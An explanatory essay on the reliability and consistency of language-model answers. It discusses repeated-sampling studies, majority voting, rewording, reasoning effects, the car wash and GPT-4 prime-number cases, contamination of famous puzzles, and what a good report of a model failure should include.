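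Vilar and colleagues warn that stable answers may be wrong. One of their examples is the true-or-false question "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal." All three models answered "true" with every prompt, but the official answer is "false" because Scrum requires the commitment. The example is debatable because something required is also possible, and many careful readers would also answer "true."

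### The 719 hypotheses

*Unstable Intelligence* by Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in the *Rutgers Business Review*, is the source of news reports that ChatGPT judged more than 700 research hypotheses ten times each. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false. They counted an answer as right if it matched the original study's result. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

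| | GPT-3.5, 2024 (%) | GPT-5 mini, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Hypotheses with both verdicts | 19.8 | 13.2 |

The last row follows from the two above it. In 2025, the model changed its verdict on about 95 of the 719 hypotheses and gave the same wrong verdict all ten times on about 100. When its verdict changed between repeats, it was right about 54% of the time, little better than chance. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* quotes Cicek as saying that there were several cases of "five true, five false".

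Coverage of the study often mixed up accuracy and consistency. ChatGPT gave the same verdict all ten times in 86.8% of cases, which is the paper's figure for consistency. It gave the correct verdict all ten times in 72.9% of cases, but SciTechDaily reported that figure as the share with consistent results, writing "only about 73%". The paper's wording adds to the confusion, because right after the 72.9% figure it concludes that the model's responses to a repeated prompt are unreliable, although more than half of the remaining hypotheses got the same wrong verdict every time.

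GPT-5 mini's average accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it looks. The model tended to call everything true, so it judged only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses correctly. Even if it judged every supported hypothesis correctly, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported for it to average 80%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, with perfect consistency. The researchers adjusted for chance by assuming that guessing gets 50%, which makes the model look much better than such a program.

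### Thirty runs of every test

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, December 2025) ran each of its tests 30 times. The revised version covers 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, which are procedures built around a model, such as asking it to work step by step or searching through many partial solutions. The six tasks range from scientific problems to writing sonnets, and include the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers.

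Single runs often ranked systems in the wrong order. On a test whose questions require several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. In a comparison of models, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs.

The researchers also measured how much each source contributed to the variance of the individual scores. About three quarters came from differences between tasks, questions and systems, including differences in which questions are hard for which systems. Only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies, and 0.6% in the comparison of models, came from what they call repeat effects. The factors they could observe did not explain the remaining 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively.

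The 0.6% repeat effect counts only changes that raise or lower the score of a whole run, so it doesn't show that repetition hardly matters. When a model gets one question right and another wrong in one run, and the reverse in the next, the changes cancel out and leave almost no repeat effect. They fall in the unexplained quarter instead, because the analysis has already accounted for each system's average performance on each question. Most of that quarter is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency.

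To find out what causes the spread between runs, Potatmitis and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Average score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Little change | No change |
| Clearer prompts and better extraction of answers | Higher | No change |
| A perfect judge of partial solutions in the Game of 24 | Higher | Smaller |
| More reasoning effort | No reliable change | No change |

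The third change helped because some strategies have the model rate its own partial solutions, and errors in these ratings send the search in different directions. The researchers conclude from the first row that random word choice alone does not explain the spread. They suggest that the servers and the random steps in some strategies also contribute.

Pinhanez and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small Llama model became far less consistent at higher temperatures. But ReasonBENCH measured the spread of total scores, which is fairly insensitive to changes in individual answers. When the Llama model's share of inconsistent questions rose from 21% to 50%, the standard deviation of its total score rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Temperature may therefore have substantially affected individual answers in ReasonBENCH without visibly affecting the totals.

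In ReasonBENCH, the typical 95% interval for an average score was about 5 percentage points wide after 3 runs, 2 to 3 points after 10, and just under 2 points after 30, so most of the narrowing came from the first ten runs. These intervals cover only the variation between runs. Some tasks have just 50 questions, so the uncertainty about how the same system would do on other questions is much larger.

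### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what share of a model's errors comes from inconsistency. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to give different answers. One measure of inconsistency, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model repeats the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are all inconsistent.

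The formula can be applied to a puzzle with two verdicts by counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a success rate of 0.7, the average error is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Variance therefore makes up 70% of the error, which equals the success rate, and the two are equal for every value of *p*. The measure adds nothing to the success rate on a single puzzle, but over many puzzles it can distinguish models with the same average. Of the three imaginary models that averaged 50%, the one that flips a coin on every puzzle has an error-incoherence of 0.5, the one with evenly spread success rates has 0.33, and the one that is certain on every puzzle has 0.

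Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. They mainly used a probability-based version of the formula, and report that other versions gave similar results. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that made the models reason for longer. This could mean that harder questions produce less consistent mistakes, so they also split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate.

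Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the second trend noisy. They suggest that failures of future AI systems on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion depends on a measure that can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a model's success rate on every puzzle goes from 0.5 to 0.9, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although two of its answers to the same puzzle disagree 18% of the time instead of 50%. Higher error-incoherence means that inconsistency accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors, even if the model changes its answers less often.

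On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues put a different random set of worked examples into the prompt for each sample. Some of the variance they measured is therefore brittleness, a response to changes in the prompt, and would not appear in repeated samples from an identical prompt.

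## Do voting, longer reasoning or better prompts make answers stable?

The simplest way to get a more stable answer from a model is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting among sampled answers for models that write out their working, and called it *self-consistency*. They expected a hard problem to have several routes to the one right answer, while mistakes would lead to many different wrong ones, so the right answer should get the most votes. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, voting with 40 samples per question raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% with one answer at temperature zero to 74.4%.

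In a puzzle with only two verdicts, every wrong sample votes for the same answer. The vote is right only if more than half of the samples are right. With 11 samples, at least six must be right, and the chance of that is

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where *p* is the success rate and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* samples out of 11.

| Success rate of one sample | Vote of 11 is right | Vote of 101 is right | Two single samples differ (%) | Two votes of 11 differ (%) |
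|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.92 | Over 0.999 | 42 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 48 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 48 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | Under 0.001 | 42 | 14 |

Voting reduces disagreement between users equally at success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, but at 0.4 it does so by giving more of them the wrong answer. At 0.5 it has no effect. In one task in the 2022 paper, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after a few flips. UL2-20B, the smallest model tested, scored 50.4% on this task without voting and 50.5% with it.

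When a puzzle has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If it comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, a vote over many samples will almost certainly be right. But on version 3 of the Alice puzzle, the better models mostly made the same mistake, so a vote would only have removed GPT-4's occasional right answers.

### Questions on which voting does harm

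Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The test had 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with 64 samples per question. It did so on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

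The share of harmed questions makes voting look worse than it is, because a question counts the same whether its chance of a right answer falls from 2% to zero or from 40% to zero. Both models were also weak, given that guessing among four options would score 25%. But the results show that agreement can be a poor sign of accuracy. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

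Stronger models make fewer errors, but voting can't correct many of the errors they still make. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest mathematics questions. The majority answer among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have found it in the other 57%.

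Giving more weight to samples in which the model seems confident did not improve on a plain vote in two studies. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model had assigned to its text, and PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried seven kinds of weighting on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

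### Where extra samples change the result

The *vote margin* is the number of votes for the most common answer minus the number for the runner-up. *Route-Verify-Vote* (Xiao, 2026) used it to decide which questions needed more samples. The test had 1,000 questions about space, time, nature and social relations. Each had four options, at least one of them correct, and a model had to choose every correct option and no others.

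Xiao ran a cut-down version of the open model Qwen3.5 on the whole test 16 times. Any two runs gave different answers to 214 questions on average. All 16 runs agreed on 457 questions, while 201 had a margin of six or less. Xiao took another 16 samples of each of those 201 questions:

| Margin after 16 samples | Questions | Modal answer changed after 16 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 90 | 29 |
| 3 to 6 | 111 | 4 |

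The answer changed on about a third of the questions with the smallest margins and on 4% of the others. Xiao did not take extra samples for questions with margins above six, but changes there would probably be rarer still, because a larger margin is harder to overturn.

Large votes need far fewer samples if more are added only when the vote is close. Accuracy was 70.7% for one run, 74.6% for a vote of 16 and 77.3% for a vote of 512. Xiao also reached 77.3% with an average of 63 samples per question, by starting with 32 and adding 32 at a time while the vote margin was below 12.

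The extra votes sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the risk was greatest where the margin was small. A large margin means that more samples are unlikely to change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Even with 512 samples per question, the model got nearly 23% of the questions wrong. GPT-4's wrong answers to version 3 of the Alice puzzle would also have had a large margin.

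### Different wordings help if someone can check the answers

Variation is useful when only one of several attempts has to succeed. In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a programming problem several times, with a new story and wording each time, and then solve each version once. The required input and output stayed the same, so the tests for the original problem could check every program.

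The method relies on models being brittle, meaning that their success rates vary between equivalent versions of a problem. For each of two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers made 30 versions of a programming problem, removed those that experts judged not to be equivalent, and collected 50 solutions to each remaining version. The success rates differed between versions by far more than chance would produce.

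Rewording can help when a model never solves the original version of a problem. If half of the new versions have a success rate of 0.2 and the other half still have a rate of zero, the average is 0.1, and ten versions will produce at least one working program 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Rewording an easy problem may make it harder, but if the success rate falls from 1 to 0.8, at least one of ten programs will still almost certainly work.

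The researchers compared the two approaches on 60 difficult problems from a public test. They then repeated the comparison using a rewritten version of each problem as the "original", so that the models could not have seen it in training. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

| Problems and model | One try, same wording | One try, new wording | 20 tries, same wording | 20 tries, new wordings |
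|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.8 | 26.5 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Public, o3-mini | 57.1 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Rewritten, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2 | 26.5 | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Rewritten, o3-mini | 56.4 | 55.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

New wordings gave no consistent benefit with one try but did better with 20. However, the gains on the rewritten problems are probably overestimated. Dalal and colleagues calculated the chance of success in 20 tries from an estimated success rate for one try, using 20 samples for the unchanged wording but 480 for the new wordings. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, but estimating that chance from 20 samples gives only 48% on average. On the public problems, where both sides of the comparison used 150 samples, the gains were less than one percentage point.

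Someone who asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to the car wash has no test to check the answers against. Ten rewordings might produce seven answers of "walk" and three of "drive", and the user would still have to choose. Dalal and colleagues point out that voting across the wordings assumes the most common answer is right. Having the right answer somewhere among the ten doesn't help either, because there are only two options and the user could list both without the chatbot.

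Running programs can partly check a model's answers. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs for the same contest question, and replaced the original vote if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Adding eight more ordinary answers from the same model hardly ever changed the vote. However, a program that runs can still solve the wrong problem, and the car wash question has nothing to calculate.

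### Does longer reasoning help?

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested whether reasoning protects models from a *red herring*, an irrelevant passage added to a problem. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems with and without a red herring, and with and without a request to explain the answer. Each model received each of the four versions of every problem five times at temperature zero. Another language model graded most of the roughly 45,400 usable answers.

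The consistency score in the table starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 each time a model changes its answer over the five runs. The last column shows how the red herring affected that score.

| Type of model | Number of models | Right without red herring (%) | Right with red herring (%) | Loss (points) | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | −0.015 |
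| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | +0.009 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | +0.017 |

The red herring lowered the three groups' scores by a similar number of percentage points, and chance could explain the differences, so Akimitsu concludes that reasoning offers no protection. But models without a reasoning mode started with fewer right answers and lost 31% of them, compared with 17% for models that reason by default.

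Akimitsu also concludes that, when misled, models without a reasoning mode repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. The difference in consistency is statistically significant but tiny, at 0.015, or about one extra switch of answer in every 13 sets of five runs. Only five models had no reasoning mode.

The temperature setting may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 ignore it, so they still sampled at random while many of the other models did not. A red herring that makes two answers closer in probability will make a model switch answers more often if it samples at random than if it always takes the most likely word.

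Althoubi better isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered each question in five mathematics and knowledge tests eight times with reasoning and eight times without. For both models on all five tests, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For Qwen3-8B on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

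Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, but the remaining errors were harder to correct by majority vote.

This casts doubt on whether reasoning generally stops a model from settling on one wrong answer. It doesn't directly contradict Akimitsu's result, which concerns how a red herring affects the consistency of all answers, right and wrong. More reasoning effort isn't a reliable remedy either, since it did not consistently reduce the spread between runs in ReasonBENCH.

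Users can also ask a model to check its own work, but Nezhurina and colleagues saw this fail in most of the conversations they observed about the Alice puzzle. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed to look for mistakes, usually missed them, and repeated the same wrong answer with assurances that it was correct.

### An instruction that worked 100 times out of 100

Akimitsu's request for a complete explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points, but it did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by the red herring. On the car wash question, a more specific instruction had a much larger effect.

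In the February 2026 study, Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions. The most effective set used STAR, a method for answering job interview questions. It told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action that would complete the task, and the result.

| Text added before the question | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Expert adviser role | 0 |
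| Role and details about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and details | 19 |
| Role, STAR, details and further background | 20 |

STAR probably works because the model has to write down the purpose of the trip before it answers. In all 17 right answers with the role and STAR alone, the task the model stated was mainly about the car, for example getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, the task was about the person.

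The gap between 6 and 17 right answers is unlikely to be due to chance. Jo also credits the details with 10 more percentage points and the background text with another 5, but the data don't support such precision. A gap as large as the one between 17 and 20 would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

The March study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same short prompt of about ten lines, the model recommended driving in all 20 samples and then in all 100 samples of a larger test. The larger test means the success rate is probably at least 96%. But the study did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it doesn't show how much STAR helped.

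Jo then put the same four steps into the system prompt of InterviewMate, Jo's product for coaching people during job interviews. That prompt had more than 60 lines and told the model to play a job candidate. The model recommended driving in 0 of 20 samples with one candidate's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's.

Jo argues that other instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model give its verdict before working through the steps. The answer that opened with "Short answer: Walk" and ended by recommending the car fits this explanation. But the long prompt also called for most answers to be 30 to 60 words and put the question in an unusual setting, a job interview. Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time or move STAR to another position, so any of them could have contributed.

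Jo had a commercial reason to study prompts. The first study began when the product, InterviewMate, answered "drive" while other chatbots answered "walk". The second study is more credible on this point because its result was bad for the product. It also corrects the first study: the original observation could not be reproduced, and tests of a short prompt are not evidence about the product's much longer one.

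Both studies use one question and two models from one company. They don't test whether STAR improves the model's judgement or just makes it recommend the car more often. Testing this would require matched pairs like those of Li and colleagues, in which a small edit makes walking the sensible choice.

### Lowering the temperature

If a model answers in one word, setting the temperature to zero has the same effect as taking a majority vote over unlimited samples, because both always give the model's more likely answer.

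Running a model at temperature zero and taking a vote can give different results when the model writes out its working. At temperature zero, the model follows a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the answer it would reach most often over many samples. PaLM-540B, for example, scored 56.5% at temperature zero and 74.4% with voting. Voting requires more computation, but it takes many lines of reasoning into account.

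A low temperature also hides how close a model is to changing its answer. At zero, a one-word puzzle that the model gets right 45% of the time at a higher temperature looks the same as one it never gets right. Jo chose a temperature of 0.7 because results at zero would have moved towards all or nothing, hiding the smaller effects of individual instructions.

Some models accept a temperature setting but don't use it. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and ignores any value it is sent. GPT-5.5 doesn't support temperature either, but when Akimitsu sent it a request through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5, it returned a normal answer and no error message.

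## What should a report of a puzzle failure contain?

Many people first hear about a puzzle failure from a screenshot or a news story, often based on one conversation. Futurism reported on Gary Smith's chat with GPT-5 about a rotated tic-tac-toe board and wrote that the model "often turns out to be strikingly dumb" when someone tests it. "Often" is a claim about frequency, but Futurism supported it with a single transcript and mentioned no attempt to repeat the conversation.

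The story also had no scoring rule. It credited GPT-5 with correctly explaining why rotating the board doesn't change the game, but criticised it for calling the centre the strongest opening move, because players commonly recommend a corner. Neither opinion is clearly wrong, since perfect play leads to a draw from any opening square. The choice of opening move is also irrelevant to whether rotation matters.

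Even the name "GPT-5" was imprecise. Futurism suggested that the model was wordy because OpenAI had decided to make it "warmer and friendlier" after users complained. If so, people who tried the puzzle on launch day used a different version with the same name.

People who had seen the same wrong answers to the car wash question disagreed about what caused them. According to IBM, sceptics took the failures as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while supporters of AI blamed the testers for leaving out information. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thought the failures typically came from smaller models or from models with thinking switched off.

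Wunderlich's published results only partly support Hay. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. A post that names only "Grok" or "ChatGPT" therefore omits whether reasoning was on, which can determine the result.

### The fall from 98% to 2%

In July 2023, headlines reported that GPT-4 had almost completely lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. They were based on *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the model's March and June versions. The researchers gave both versions 500 numbers, asking whether each was prime and telling the model to think step by step. The score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

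Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described the test correctly and called the result a reversal in "apparent accuracy". Confino (2023), in Fortune's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, wrongly reported that the researchers had asked about one number, 17077, many times. That would have measured the model's success rate on one question, but the actual test measured its accuracy across 500 different questions.

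Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University identified the problem with the test in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They then tried 500 composite numbers, which can be divided into smaller factors. The March version nearly always called these prime too, while the June version nearly always called them composite. The model's usual guess had changed, and the test scored this change as a loss of ability.

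Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's *capability*, what it can do, and its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies often adjust behaviour with further training, which can bring out a capability or suppress it. In this case, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the capability had ever existed. In March, GPT-4 would list the possible divisors of a number and then state that none worked, without doing any division.

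Chen and colleagues added 500 randomly chosen composite numbers when they revised the paper. The first three rows below come from their results. The last is calculated from the first two, given that 89% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are composite.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4 in March, right (%) | GPT-4 in June, right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 500 composite numbers | 70.4 | 99.8 |
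| Both sets together | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Numbers picked at random from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73 | 89 |

The same two models can therefore show a collapse, a smaller decline or an improvement, depending on the mix of primes and composites. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper's text gives 99.7%, an addition error). That answer is usually right for a random number, but it doesn't show that the model can tell primes from composites.

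The March version's score of 84% could also be reached by looking only at the last digit of each number. No prime in this range ends in an even digit or a 5, but 67% of the composite numbers do. Someone who called those numbers composite and the rest prime would get every prime and 67% of the composite numbers right, for a total of 84%. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but its score isn't evidence that it used a better method.

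This also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor got a much worse result for the March version on composite numbers. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts, and only about 5% of the composite numbers in the range have no factor that small.

Their reply also criticised the scoring of a programming test, on which GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10%. The researchers had checked whether each answer would run without editing. The June version tended to add text around its code, which made the answer fail even if the code was correct.

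The changes could still cause trouble for users. In June, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behaviour, like a loss of capability, can break a working product. Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

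Chen and colleagues reported far more than most people who post a failure. They named the dated versions of the models, gave the temperature (0.1) and published their prompts and the models' answers, which made it easy for critics to find the mistake. The first version of the paper lacked a control, a set of questions to which the right answer was "no".

### What publicity does to a puzzle

Once a puzzle is famous, a right answer may show only that the model has seen the solution. Web search can make this happen quickly. In one Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered that one should take the car, and cited web pages about the "AI car wash test", including their explanation of why models fail it. In February, the same model had given its few right answers for a mistaken reason about calories and pollution.

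Exposure through training takes longer because a user who corrects a chatbot doesn't change the underlying model. The model learns only when its developer trains it again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff and lists public web pages among the training data. The car wash question spread in February, so both models may have learned from pages that discuss it.

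Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that people could no longer reproduce the car wash failure at home because "it's been learned". She said the same of a puzzle about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, which is an upside-down cup. Her claim was too broad, at least for the car wash, because models can still fail a puzzle after its answer has been published and is available to them. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

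Testers can limit what a model finds through search. *The Carwash Test*, the methodology page for the collection of 89 single tries, describes six runs on Microsoft Copilot in which the prompt included extra instructions to ignore web search, files and earlier conversations. Those instructions changed the prompt, so the six results are not directly comparable with the other 83. Turning off search in the settings avoids this problem where the product allows it.

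Neither method removes the effect of what a model learned in training. To check for that effect, a tester needs to give the same model a new puzzle of the same type on the same day. If the model solves the famous puzzle but fails the new one, memory is a likely explanation for its success. If it solves both, exposure to the famous puzzle matters much less.

Large test operators use similar precautions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on questions they could not have seen, starting with models that process both images and text. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, Anthropic filtered out programming problems that Claude Mythos Preview might have memorised. The model's success rate stayed about the same however strict the filter was.

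### Patches and real improvement

In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman argues that exaggerated claims about AI often come true later. A company claims that its AI can do something, critics show that it can't, and within a year it can do that or something close to it. He contrasts this with cases such as Theranos, whose promised blood-testing technology never worked.

This pattern is a good reason to date every failure. The o1 transcripts from January 2025 are still evidence about o1, but they are poor evidence about models released a year or more later. The pattern doesn't make the original claim true, though, and someone who buys a product in year T needs to know what it can do that year. The words "or something like it" in Gelman's account also leave room to argue about whether a claim has come true.

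Gelman expects companies to build something more general that brings the model closer to understanding, rather than just "put in a patch" for one embarrassing question. His readers disagreed about whether this happens. One asked for evidence of any improvement beyond guessing words better. Another claimed that companies respond to each published glitch by generating data to train the model to avoid it.

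Readers also disagreed about the word "patch". One objected that nobody can open a model with billions of parameters and correct a single answer. Another, who posts as "Somebody", said developers can train the model on handwritten examples of good answers, train it to prefer the better of several answers it produces, or add instructions to the hidden text before the user's message. The reader who had asked for evidence replied that all three methods cover a weak point and therefore count as patches.

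Somebody accepted the word but added that further training always has unpredictable effects on other answers. James Zou, who worked on the prime number study, gave Fortune a similar explanation for the changes in GPT-4, saying that training a model to do better at some tasks can make it worse at others.

Testing models on new puzzles can settle the practical part of this dispute, because a narrow fix helps with the published question and little else. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the Alice puzzle, it learned to solve most versions of that puzzle but still did badly on the related Bob puzzle. A more general improvement would have raised its score on both. A company's training could produce the same narrow improvement without anyone intending a patch, because the puzzle was on the web.

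### How laboratories and leaderboards report results

Professional testers now publish many of the details that viral posts leave out, although their practices vary. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions and attempts for each of the nine tests in the company's main index. The tests range from one attempt at each of 3,000 factual questions to five attempts at each of 40 science problems. The company generally uses a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value.

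Most of its scores are averages over all attempts. One of its separate tests, AA-AnalystAgent, uses the stricter pass^5, which requires success in all five attempts.

Repeated attempts can't make up for a small number of questions. For a score near 50%, the standard error on the 3,000 factual questions is about 0.9 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks and three attempts at each, it is between 3.6 and 6.2 points. The higher figure applies if a model gets the same result on all three attempts at each task.

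Scores can also change when the tested models stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade some of its tests and reported that this raised scores slightly. It gave its index a new version number, so readers can avoid comparing scores from before and after the change. The research group Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for each model in its own index, along with the exact model version and its release date.

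Anthropic's September system card states which of the two configurations each test used. It also describes a small drop in accuracy on factual questions as "within error bars", so readers know not to treat it as a real decline. Its figures for other companies' models mostly come from those companies or from public leaderboards, so they may reflect different settings. The April card's standard scores were averages over five trials, according to *Section 6*.

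Saving the model's version with each answer makes it easier to find transcripts attributed to the wrong model. Even developers can make this mistake. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

### Official guidance

Government guidance on these questions is new and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft advice on running and reporting automated tests in January 2026. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

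A second NIST document, February's *New Report*, distinguishes between *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on all similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also allow for the choice of questions. Repeated samples of the car wash question alone don't measure generalized accuracy.

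NIST also recommends separating differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, their results were more consistent on any single question but varied more from one question to another than on the argument task.

The most detailed advice comes from *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Testers should run several trials of each question, report the uncertainty, and keep the full record of inputs and outputs. They should also record the model version, the provider and all settings. The provider matters because two companies may run the same model with different numerical precision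 or limits on text length, which can change its abilities.

The network also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another. If a tester tries 20 wordings of a puzzle and publishes only the one that fails, the result reflects the number of attempts as well as the model's ability. If another language model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

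This guidance is for organisations that run large tests, and the network has not settled which steps matter most when money is short. For a single puzzle, most of the steps take little time or money. Ten short answers take a few minutes to collect, and the prompt and settings fit in a few lines.

### Rewriting a vague claim

A typical post about the car wash question might read, "GPT-5 doesn't even know you need your car at the car wash." The table lists what a useful report needs and what Wunderlich's article provides for GPT-5.

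| Item | Why readers need it | GPT-5 in Opper's test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and settings | Versions and thinking modes give different answers | "GPT-5", default settings, no system prompt |
| Full prompt | Small changes in wording can change the verdict | Published, with the two permitted answers |
| Number of samples | One answer can't show how often the model fails | Ten in the repeated test |
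| Scoring rule | A right verdict may have a wrong reason | "Drive" counts as right, whatever the reason |
| Control puzzle | The model may always favour one answer | None |
| Human comparison | People may also find the question confusing | 10,000 people, one answer each |
| Date | Models change and answers spread | February 2026 |

With these details, the claim becomes:

> In a test that Opper published in February 2026 ...

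The new version contradicts the original post, since GPT-5 usually recommended driving and explained in at least some answers that the car had to be there. But the article doesn't give the dated version of GPT-5 or the values of the default settings. It also lacks a control, which someone could run by asking GPT-5 ten times about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card and counting how often it still recommends driving.

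Publishing every answer lets readers apply a different scoring rule. Opper's data file contains the reasons a model gave in each call, as well as a tally such as "drive:0, walk:10", so anyone who thinks a right verdict should count only with the right reason can rescore the answers. A short post has no room for every answer, but it can link to the data and give the count, as in "GPT-5 got the car wash question wrong in 3 of 10 tries."
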